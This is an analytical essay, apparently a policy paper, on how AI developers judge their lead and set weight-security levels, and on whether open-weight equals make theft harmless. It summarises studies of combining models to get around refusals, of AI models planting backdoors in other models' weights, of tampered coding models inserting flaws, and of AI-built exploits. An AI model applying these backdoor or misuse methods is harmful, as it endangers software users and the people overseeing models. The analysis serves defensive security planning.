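OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025. Williams and colleagues mention this as the kind of cooperation that could support comparisons between competitors. But it was a safety evaluation, and a company in such an exchange can choose which models to submit. It has little reason to show a competitor its best unreleased model, since the tests could reveal research advances as well as a score.

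Government institutes are better placed to test unreleased models because they don't compete with the developers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, and OpenAI said it would have government agencies test Astra. An institute that tests several companies' models on the same private tasks can compare them directly. One outside tester found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that no other frontier model had managed, and estimated that the attack would take an expert more than ten hours.

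Such tests can still underestimate a model. Outside testers who assessed Mythos Preview's AI research skills had an early version and too little time to run many experiments, so their results are only a lower bound on those skills.

Governments also lack agreed tests for some of the most important abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, observes that none exist for hacking, weapons work or an AI system's ability to improve itself. Under the framework, CAISI would develop these tests later with the companies it measures. Bailey goes further and argues that the United States has no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk.

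Testing with a developer's consent doesn't cover laboratories in hostile states. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies get better at collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI development. That might help a government judge its country's lead, but the agencies could seldom share the details with a company choosing a security level.

#### Reports to regulators

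Regulators can ask for information about internal models, and the EU Code already requires providers to hand over certain records on request. Reports can go out of date quickly, though. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model discussed in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, but before the month ended Anthropic's staff were using the significantly stronger Mythos Preview. Anyone who used that report to estimate Anthropic's lead would have based the estimate on the wrong model.

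Estimating a lead also depends on which models developers have to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes covering any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research, development or operations. It rejects a narrower definition limited to models that only the developer can use. The proposed definition suits a regulator worried about what models do inside a company. To estimate a lead, the regulator would also need to know about finished models that nobody is using yet, since a thief could use them.

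Confidential reports help the regulator but not the other companies. If each company applies a lead-based rule to itself, the regulator has to tell each one at least roughly how its models compare with its rivals' models.

#### A third party that reveals only the lead

An independent body could test every developer's best model and tell each company only whether it is ahead and by roughly how much. In the example, the company would learn that it leads by less than 5 points, without seeing the rival's score of 158. No AI developers appear to use such an arrangement yet.

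Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the independent body. In a classic problem, which gives *Beyond Yao's Millionaires* (2024) its title, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Secure multi-party computation solves this by letting several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) describes such methods as fast enough for practical use, but doesn't apply them to comparisons between AI developers.

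The calculation would keep the scores secret, but it wouldn't prove they were true. A company that wanted to avoid SL4 could enter a low score or test a weaker model. It could also discover a rival's score by entering a series of false ones. If it knew the rival's score was between 150 and 166, four comparisons would narrow it to a one-point range. An independent party would therefore have to run the tests and limit the number of comparisons. The consortium of CAISI and industry that IFP proposes for developing verification technology could take on some of this work.

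### Three judgements a company must get right

A company that wants to lower its protection because of a competitor needs to know more than the competitor's score. Williams and colleagues divide the justification into three steps and explain how each can go wrong.

- The company determines that the other model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. It may overestimate the model, because competitors' announcements can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate. Companies have trouble even with their own models: when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, it had not yet established whether the model needed them.
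- The company determines that the other developer's safeguards are weaker. It may underestimate them, because developers keep some safeguards secret and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal them all. Two developers can also reach equivalent protection by different methods.
- The company determines that lowering its own protection would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It has to define "meaningfully" and decide which measures it can safely reduce. For misuse, criminals must also know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two of these conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

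Companies also tend to overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and commercial pressure makes this worse. A decision that depends on several judgements can be unreliable even when each judgement is moderately reliable. If a company has an 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all three right is 0.8³, or about 51%.

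A competitor's weight security is especially hard to judge. Customers can see whether a model refuses a request, but they can't see who has access to its weights or how well the developer would notice a break-in, which a good security team keeps secret. A clause like Google's, which accepts protection that matches that of similar models, depends on knowing those details.

Comparing against an open-weight model makes the first two steps much easier. The company can download that model and test it, and it knows published weights have no protection against copying. If its chance of judging the model's ability correctly rises to 95%, and the comparison of safeguards becomes certain, the overall chance is 0.95 × 1 × 0.8, or 76%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether stealing one model adds to the risk when another is free to download.

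### Weighing too much protection against too little

A company that is unsure of its lead can make two mistakes. It can pay for SL4 when it isn't ahead, or stay at SL3 when it is. Let *p* be the probability that it is ahead, *A* the net cost of protecting needlessly and *B* the net cost of relaxing wrongly. Choosing SL4 has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and staying at SL3 has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. SL4 is the better choice when

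*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If wrongly relaxing security is as bad as protecting the model needlessly, the company should choose SL4 whenever it is more likely than not to be ahead. If wrongly relaxing security is nine times as bad, the company should choose SL4 whenever its probability of being ahead is above 10%.

Little public information exists about *A*, the loss from too much security. The best recent example is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes what the company did after a security incident and the first warnings about Astra. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. At 14 points a year, two weeks without progress would mean a loss of about half a point.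 Much of this effort went into containing the models, so it is only a loose guide to what a company gives up by protecting weights from thieves.

To apply the formula to the invented example, suppose that the rival with the hidden model works for a hostile state, which is also the most likely thief. The rival's public model scores 154, so to match the company's 160, its hidden model would have to be 6 points better, which is about five months of progress. That is longer than Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private but shorter than the six months OpenAI kept GPT-4 private. The company therefore estimates a 70% chance that it is ahead and a 30% chance that the rival is level with it.

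The remaining figures are also invented and cover the next six months. SL4 costs $300 million more than SL3, including the cost of research delays, and cuts the chance of theft from 5% to 2%. A theft would do $50 billion of damage if the company is ahead. If the state already has an equal model, a theft would still do $2 billion of damage because the stolen copy could spread to others.

- If the company is ahead, SL4 prevents 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion of expected damage, for $300 million. Staying at SL3 would be a $1.2 billion mistake.
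- If the rival is level, SL4 prevents 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million, for the same price. Choosing SL4 would be a $240 million mistake.

The formula gives 240 / (240 + 1,200), or about 17%. The company estimates a 70% chance that it is ahead, well above that threshold, so it should choose SL4. Even if it thought the rival was probably level, it should still choose SL4 as long as it put its chance of being ahead above 17%.

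The answer changes if a theft would do less damage. With $12 billion at stake instead of $50 billion, SL4 would prevent $360 million of expected damage if the company were ahead, so wrongly staying at SL3 would cost only $60 million. The required probability rises to 240 / (240 + 60), or 80%, and the company should stay at SL3. The company's estimate of its lead is the same in both cases, so knowing what a thief could do with the model matters at least as much as knowing its rivals' scores.

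In the $50 billion case, the company chooses SL4 and has a 30% chance of wasting $240 million, an expected loss of $72 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $72 million for a third party that could reliably tell it whether the rival was level with it.

These estimates include damage to everyone, and most of it would fall on people outside the company. If the company bore only a tenth of the damage, SL4 would save it an expected $150 million in the $50 billion case but cost $300 million. Considering only its own finances, the company would stay at SL3 even if it were certain it was ahead.

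## Does an equally capable open-weight model make theft harmless?

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so a company can find out with some confidence whether its own closed model is still better. If it isn't, the company has to decide whether a theft would still do harm. Google's security clauses and the EU's exemption are both based on the assumption that it would do little harm, since the thief could have downloaded a model at least as good.

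That assumption combines five claims:

1. The harm from a theft comes from what the thief can do afterwards.
2. An available open-weight model is as capable as the stolen one in every way that matters.
3. The thief knows about the open-weight model and can run it just as easily.
4. Having both models is no better than having the open-weight one alone.
5. The stolen weights hold nothing else of value.

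If all five are true, a thief gains nothing they couldn't have downloaded, so preventing the theft prevents little harm. If some are only partly true, the theft does less harm but still some. The argument also applies only from the day the open-weight model comes out, because a copy stolen earlier had no free equivalent.

### Counting only the added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) worked out this reasoning in detail in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about publishing weights, not stealing them, but the central question in both cases is what people can do afterwards that they couldn't do before. In their six-step method, an analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the existing risk, lists the defences against it, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining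 assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. A typical incomplete study showed that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but didn't examine whether the same information was already on the internet, so it didn't show that the model made anyone more dangerous.

They also tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk from open models to be low for finding flaws in software, because hackers had used automated tools for this for years and defenders could use the new models too. But they judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models could learn to depict a specific person and ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and defenders had few good options.

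The verdict on software flaws is out of date. It rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, but AISI has since recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, in two closed models from April 2026. The method doesn't depend on that verdict, though. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the new model would add, and compared the model with three downloadable Chinese models as well as closed ones.

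The method suits theft better than publication in one respect. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the risks. A theft has almost no public benefits, so a company only has to compare the added harm with the cost of preventing the theft. The method also keeps a company from blaming a theft for harm that a free download would have caused anyway.

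### Equal scores can hide unequal skills

The argument holds only if the open-weight model matches the stolen one in every dangerous skill, and overall scores can't show that. On a set of difficult science questions from CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a tie within measurement error. But on a test of building attacks on Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. A company that looked only at the science scores would conclude that Opus 4.8 was no longer worth stealing, but a hacker would still gain a lot from it.

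Two models can perform equally well on short hacking tasks but differ widely in performance on long ones, as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did in AISI's tests.

This could happen when an attack has many steps. Suppose it has 32, as AISI's does, and the attacker gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish the whole attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). A model that succeeds 98% of the time will finish it about 52% of the time. A three-point difference per step, which a company might dismiss as noise, makes the full attack almost three times as likely to succeed. Real attackers can retry some steps, which narrows the difference, but a small gap in skill can still lead to a large gap in harm.

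OpenAI had to judge a similarly close case in biology when it decided whether to release gpt-oss. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's closed frontier models on practical laboratory knowledge. The leading open-weight models of the time performed about as well. OpenAI's study still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities.

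The version of the model tested matters too, because a thief can remove a model's trained-in refusals. CAISI tested closed models without their external filters but left the trained-in refusals active in every model, so even its scores don't show how the models would compare with refusals removed.

A defender of the argument can answer most of these objections by asking for a better comparison. The company would test each dangerous skill separately, use both long and short tasks, remove both models' refusals, and relax its security only if the open-weight model was clearly at least as good at every skill. Such a comparison is feasible, and a company that passed it would have a much stronger case than one that cited an index.

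But the list can only include dangers that someone has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that safety tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Similarly, a test can reveal a difference between two models, but even a hundred tied tests don't prove that there is none. The claim is most believable when the open-weight model is well ahead, because it could then be weaker than expected in some area and still match the closed one.

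### Whether the thief would use the open-weight model

A thief who doesn't know about the open-weight model, or can't easily run it, may still gain from stealing an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues doubt that bad actors will always know about a competitor's model or be able to switch to it easily.

Someone planning a biological weapon might use the most famous model without knowing that a lesser-known one would help more. If the company behind the famous model then dropped its safeguards, the attack would become more likely to succeed, even though a more dangerous model was already available. Someone who does know about an open-weight model might still not switch to it, because running it takes hardware and technical work, while using a closed service takes only an account.

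Evidence from security companies suggests that switching to self-hosted models is an obstacle for ordinary criminals. ThreatDown traced the infrastructure behind some of the most active malicious AI tools and found that their makers rented models from mainstream AI providers. Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* describes criminals' attempts to host their own models as "aspirational but limited". Both companies sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the threat but no obvious reason to invent this pattern.

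These criminals can download models that rarely refuse, so the remaining obstacles to using them are probably hardware, convenience and the quality of the answers. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of guardrails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also reports thousands of text models modified to disable their safeguards. Some models hardly need modifying. In tests by SaferAI that The Next Web describes, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish the hacking test.

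These obstacles matter much less for the theft of weights. A thief has to run the stolen model on their own machines, just as they would a downloaded one, so they lose the convenience of a hosted service either way. A group that can break into a leading AI company will also know about Kimi K3. The two conditions that Williams and colleagues call questionable for customers are therefore much more likely to hold for weight thieves.

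Running costs are the main exception. A closed model might match the best open-weight model at a tenth of the size, so a thief could get the same abilities on much cheaper hardware. So far, though, prices have been higher for the closed models. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI used the developers' advertised prices to calculate a cost per task of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Prices include the seller's profit, so they are only a rough guide to what a thief would spend on computing. A company could make the comparison properly because it knows its own model's size.

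Ordinary criminals may also overcome the obstacles before long. In a study covering about a year, Anthropic found that the share of actors using AI for hacking whom it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. As attackers become more skilled, more of them will be able to host a model themselves. An open-weight model would then be a better substitute for a stolen one, but only because attackers would be doing more harm with the open-weight model.

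### Using two models together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether combining models with different strengths increases misuse. They gave difficult but harmless work to a strong closed model that refuses harmful requests, and easy but malicious work to a weaker open model that mostly complies.

They tried this on four tasks: writing working programs with deliberate security flaws, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts and writing tweets to turn people against a politician. They also had single models work through the same divided tasks, to check that the gains came from combining different models. The table gives the better single-model result in each case.

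| Task | Models | Best result alone | Result together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with deliberate flaws | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Programs with deliberate flaws | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 21.5% |

Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the tweets' readers. Combining models improved success by 5% when the tweets had to influence one simulated reader and by 33% when they had to influence two at once. But on the programming task, Mixtral 8x7B did no better with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the closed models, than alone.

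These results are from 2024, and every model in them is now obsolete. GPT-4 judged the programs and scripts, because hiring security experts to check 12,000 answers would have cost too much. But the largest gains are too big for judging errors to explain easily.

The experiments are weaker evidence about theft than they first appear, because most of the gain came from getting useful work out of a strong model that refused to do the whole task. A thief with stolen weights can remove the refusals and doesn't need a second model to get around them. The argument depends on whether two equally strong models that both comply are better than one, which Jones and colleagues did not set out to test.

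One of their pairs, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku, comes close. On the hacking scripts, each model managed 10.8% at best when working alone, and Haiku answered some requests instead of refusing them all. Together they reached 17.7%, or 23 of the 130 tasks instead of 14, a difference that could still be chance. Some of the gain may also have come from getting around Haiku's remaining refusals. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that equally capable models can complement each other.

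Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that access to a guarded frontier model could improve an open-source model in one hazardous field, closing about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model. This partly supports the case for relaxing weight security. If attackers can get some of a closed model's abilities through its public service, stealing the weights adds less than comparing the model with downloadable ones alone would suggest.

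How much a second model adds depends on whether the two fail at the same tasks. Suppose each model solves half of a set of tasks and the attacker can tell when one has succeeded. The second model adds nothing if both fail on the same half, but if their failures are unrelated, the attacker can solve 75% of the tasks by using both. A stolen model adds less as more good models become available to download. With three open-weight models whose failures are unrelated, the attacker could solve 87.5% of the tasks, and stealing a fourth such model would raise that only to about 94%.

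So a second model probably adds something, though the addition may be small. It is likely to be largest when only one open-weight model has caught up, and when the closed model comes from a developer with different data and methods. A company that relies on a single equally capable open-weight model to make theft harmless should still expect some harm this way.

### What else the weights are worth

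A thief might want the weights for something other than the model's abilities. A rival, for instance, might want to learn how the model was trained. The weights reveal a good deal about how a model is built, but they don't record the training process, so the rival would learn more about the methods from the company's code, documents or staff. A company that relaxes security for its weights should therefore still protect its research as strictly as before.

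A model's commercial value falls sharply once an equally capable model is free. Anyone who openly sells a service based on stolen weights risks a lawsuit, whereas many open-weight licences allow commercial use. A rival might still want the closed model for its particular style or its skill in a profitable niche. Such a theft would hurt the owner but pose little threat to public safety. Companies have enough reason to protect their profits without a regulator requiring it.

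Theft is harder to call harmless when the stolen model is still in service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, because closed services limit and monitor what users try. Stolen weights would match the live model more closely than any open-weight model. The thief could look for weaknesses in private, without risking a ban, and then exploit them against the live service and its customers.

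Another developer's downloadable model, however capable, is a poor substitute for this purpose because its weaknesses may be different. The stolen weights lose value to a thief when the company retires the model, but not all of it if the company builds the successor from the same base, since the two may share weaknesses. A company should therefore check whether the model or a close relative is still in use before deciding that the weights are worth no more to a thief than a downloadable model.

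### Copying a model and tampering with it

Some harms depend on both what a model can do and how many people run it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model would roughly double the risk, to 1.99% if the two chances are independent. A thief who runs a stolen model without oversight adds to this risk even if they could have downloaded an equally capable model. But thousands of people may already be running the open-weight model without oversight, so one more operator usually adds little.

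Tampering is a more serious problem for the argument. Instead of taking a copy of the weights, an intruder could change the original and leave it in place. In the standard computer security terms used in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), theft is a failure of confidentiality, because someone learns what should be secret, and tampering is a failure of integrity, because the system is no longer what its owner thinks it is.

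A tampered model could perform worse, or it could serve the intruder while appearing normal. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which foreign agents alter a popular coding model so that it adds subtle flaws to software for American organisations. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the model for nine months before its developer notices.

A free, equally capable model does nothing to prevent this. The victims are the people who use the original, and they have no reason to switch because they don't know anything is wrong. The harm depends on how many people trust the model and what they use it for, not on its lead, so a widely used model well behind the frontier could be a better target than a more capable unreleased one.

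Even if theft were harmless, a company would still need security against tampering, which is a separate risk. Many of the same measures prevent both. For example, if a company stops vetting the people with access to its weights because theft no longer matters, it also makes tampering easier.

One argument for relaxed security is that a closed service is fairly easy to repair. Once the company discovers the tampering, it can replace the model for every customer at once. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it. However, replacing a closed model doesn't fix the software that the tampered version has already written.

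Weight security is also only part of the defence. Banerjee and Aarne think attackers are most likely to tamper with a model through its training data, some of which comes from public websites the company doesn't control. They are more worried about an intruder replacing the whole file with a corrupted model than about crude changes to the weights, which tend to damage the model's performance and are easy to spot by comparing it with saved versions.

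Direct changes to the weights may need more attention than that ranking suggests. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (November 2026) found that AI models can insert hidden behaviour into another model's weights while largely preserving its normal performance, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded with all three models tested. A company that waits for performance to drop could miss such a change. It would do better to compute a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file, and compare it with a signed record before deploying the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this check for detecting replaced files, and it detects edited ones equally well.

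Rules that relax weight security rarely distinguish theft from tampering. Google says its security measures are meant to prevent both the theft and the unauthorised modification of weights, but its clause on public models with weaker security lets the company lower the whole security level. The EU's exemption likewise removes limits on access that would hinder tampering as well as theft.

### Criminals, rivals and states

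Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes help identify who could steal a model, who could use it and who would download an open-weight model instead.

The argument holds best for a lone criminal, who has little of any of these. Such a person is unlikely to steal a well-guarded model and may not be able to run it. If they can run a large model, they can choose from thousands of free ones without guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of likely tamperers because stealing weights or committing ordinary cybercrime earns more for less work.

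Google uses a related argument when it recommends security for models that help with weapons of mass destruction. The people who would gain most have few or moderate resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to pose much of a theft threat at the level SL3 is meant to stop. This argument fails if someone more capable steals the model and passes it on to them. That risk matters less when an equally capable open-weight model exists, because the leaked copy would give them little they didn't already have.

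The argument that an equally capable open-weight model makes theft harmless is weaker when the thief is a rival company. The rival gains little ability from the theft, since it can run the open-weight model just as easily and legally, but it may want to learn how the owner built its model or copy a particular commercial strength. Most of that harm falls on the owner, so for public safety the argument holds almost as well for a legitimate rival as for a lone criminal, unless the rival is working for a government.

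The claim that an equally capable open-weight model makes theft harmless is weakest for states. States use open-weight models when they are good enough. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. A state that only wanted general ability would have little reason to steal a model no better than an open-weight one. But states have the experts to exploit a small advantage in one skill, the computing power to run several models together and the patience to study a service for weaknesses. Banerjee and Aarne also consider states the most likely to tamper with a model, followed by insiders and terrorist groups.

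An equally capable open-weight model is the best substitute for criminals, while states still have other reasons to break in. If a company that finds such a model keeps any protection beyond the basics, it should choose the measures with state attackers in mind, rather than keeping SL3 to stop criminals and dropping the extra SL4 measures against states.

### Which protections a company can relax

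The invented example of SL4 costs shows why it helps to separate copying from tampering. In that example, SL4 cost $300 million more than SL3 over six months and cut the chance of theft by three percentage points. Suppose an equally capable model is now free to download, and a theft would do only $1 billion of damage. SL4 would prevent $30 million of expected damage from theft, a tenth of its extra cost.

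Suppose that SL4 also cuts the chance of successful tampering from 1% to 0.4%, and that tampering with a model used by millions would do $100 billion of damage. SL4 then prevents another $600 million of expected damage, so it is worth its price even though theft hardly matters. However, if signing its models and controlling who can change them would give the company the same protection for $50 million, it should buy those measures and drop the rest of SL4.

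In practice, this means treating read access to the weights differently from write access, because a thief only needs to read the file, while a tamperer has to alter or replace it. The table applies to a company that has carefully compared its model with the open-weight model on each dangerous skill and found the open-weight model at least as good.

| Measure | Main purpose | Once an equal is downloadable |
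|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave the weight store | Stops copying | Can go for retired models; keep a looser limit for models in service |
| Very small number of staff who can read the weights | Stops copying | Can rise, especially for research copies |
| Isolated network for the weights | Stops both | Can go for research copies; keep it for the master copy behind a public service |
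| Limits on who can change the weights or put a model into service | Stops tampering | Keep |
| Signed models, checksums and tamper-proof logs | Reveals tampering | Keep |
| Checks on training data | Stops tampering | Keep |
| Staff vetting and detection of break-ins | Stops both | Keep |

The measures in the first two rows are among those that slow researchers down most, while signing a file or logging a change takes them little time. A company could therefore relax the first two rows, keep signing and logging, and recover much of its lost productivity without making its public service easier to corrupt.

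The table applies only if the company can relax protection for one model without exposing others. Companies often develop several models on the same systems, and a newer internal model may be well ahead of any open-weight model. If the same network controls protect the weights of both the newer model and an older one, the company has to move the older model elsewhere before relaxing any controls.

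## How long a lead lasts and whether security can follow it

A model with no downloadable equal today will probably have one within months. Keeping its weights secret therefore protects a temporary lead. How much security that lead justifies depends on how long it lasts, what people can do in that time, and whether the developer can build the protection before the lead ends.

### Secrecy as a number of months

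Let *L* be the number of months between the day a developer finishes a model and the day an equally capable open-weight model comes out. If a thief copies the weights after *t* months, the theft gives a head start of

head start = *L* − *t*

or zero if the open-weight model is already out. In the invented example, the company's model scores 160, the best downloadable model scores 146, and downloadable models gain 2 points a month, so *L* is seven months. A copy stolen on the first day is worth seven months to the thief. A copy stolen after five months is worth two.

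Early thefts therefore do more harm than late ones. If a thief is equally likely to succeed in any month and the harm is proportional to the head start, then the expected harm is proportional to *L*²/2, the sum of the head starts as they shrink from *L* to zero over the lead. Doubling the length of the lead quadruples the expected harm of leaving the model unguarded, because the thief has twice as long to steal it and gains twice as much on average.

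Late protection is worth surprisingly little on the same assumptions. If it arrives after *b* months, the share of the expected harm it can still prevent is

((*L* − *b*) / *L*)²

Security that arrives halfway through a seven-month lead can prevent at most a quarter of the harm.

The formula covers only the thief's head start, so it leaves out tampering and other harms that remain after a matching model is released. It also requires a forecast of *L*, which nobody knows until that release. Rough forecasts are possible, though. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* quotes Z.ai's founder predicting that an open-weight model would match Claude Fable before the first quarter of 2027. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 in November 2026.

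### Why the leader seldom gets to relax

Suppose the leading company in the example finishes a new model every four months, each 8 points better than the last, while downloadable models keep gaining 2 points a month.

| Month | Company's newest model | Best downloadable model | Lead in points | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 146 | 14 | 7 |
| 1 | 160 | 148 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 160 | 152 | 8 | 4 |
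| 4 | 168 | 154 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 | 168 | 160 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 176 | 162 | 14 | 7 |

The 160-point model loses its lead in month seven, but by then the company has had a better one for three months. If a rule let companies relax security for a model once an equal one became downloadable, the company could do so for each old model in turn, but never for its best. The company would lose its lead only if a new model took more than seven months. A follower whose best model scored 148 could relax security for it after one month.

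A rule requiring SL4 for leads of more than six months would have even odder results. The newest model would need SL4 for its first month but not for the next three, and then its successor would need it.

Real leads have followed the same pattern. SemiAnalysis describes how the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B seemed to bring GPT-4's ability within reach in December 2023, before GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o moved ahead. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o a year later, but OpenAI had already released its first o1 reasoning models. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched February's closed models only after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had surpassed them in April. Llama 3.1 was an exception, as it briefly caught up with the leading closed models in 2024.

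### What attackers and defenders can do in a few months

Some of the best evidence on the value of a few months' lead comes from the patch gap, the time between a software company publishing a security fix and users receiving it. During that gap, attackers can read the fix, work out the flaw it repairs, and attack people who don't have the update yet. This used to take scarce expertise. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do this with fixes to Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users.

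The researchers, who work with Epoch AI, imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who loaded it. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including the test environment and preliminary runs.

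Against the most recent versions of Firefox, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the one revealed by the fix, to get past the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. The team spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks on Chrome, but those attacks failed. A thief might therefore still gain something from a stronger closed model, though the team didn't test one.

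Closed models had this kind of ability first. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so someone who stole Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April would have had a head start of more than four months. At Firefox's current pace of one update a week, the thief would have had about twenty releases to attack in that time.

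Defenders can use the same months to find and fix vulnerabilities, as long as attackers don't have the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, and those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In February, Anthropic had already used an earlier, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 22 Firefox vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

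An early theft would have largely cancelled this advantage, because attackers could have used the same model to search the same software for flaws while defenders were still fixing them. The harm from losing a leading model therefore includes defenders' lost preparation time as well as what the thief gains.

How much defenders can finish in a few months is less clear. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But GLM-5.3 broke into every Firefox version that Epoch AI tested in the autumn, months after Mozilla's burst of fixes. Fixes also take time to reach everyone. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update.

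Attackers may be slow as well. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites Lambert's observation on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its weights came out. This is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but weak evidence about quiet ones, since victims often don't know which tools an intruder used and a month is a short time to discover a break-in.

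### Models that speed up AI research

*AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary who stole model weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". But open-weight models catch up in months, so a theft seems unlikely to erase years of advantage unless the stolen model also helps the thief make faster progress.

Suppose a state with its own AI laboratory steals a model that multiplies the speed of its research by *s*. Before a match becomes downloadable, the theft gives it

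extra progress = (*s* − 1) × (*L* − *t*)

If the model doubles the speed of research and the state steals it on the first day, the state makes fourteen months of progress in seven. Once the matching open-weight model is released, everyone else can speed up too, but the state keeps its extra seven months of progress. If it uses that progress to build a model that speeds up research further, its advantage grows. Anthropic gives a related reason for its threshold on automated AI research, namely that faster progress in AI alone could make the other dangers in its policy develop very quickly.

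In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, argues that once AI does much of the work of AI research, a country whose effort an adversary sabotages might never catch up. The country could have days, weeks or months to recover, and Thiergart says nobody knows which. Because this argument is about sabotage more than theft, it applies even if a rival's models are just as good.

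The main reply is that research needs computing power as well as a good model, both to run many copies of the model and to run the experiments they propose. Anthropic's policy notes that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress. If a thief had only enough chips to speed up research by a quarter, seven months with the stolen model would bring less than two extra months of progress.

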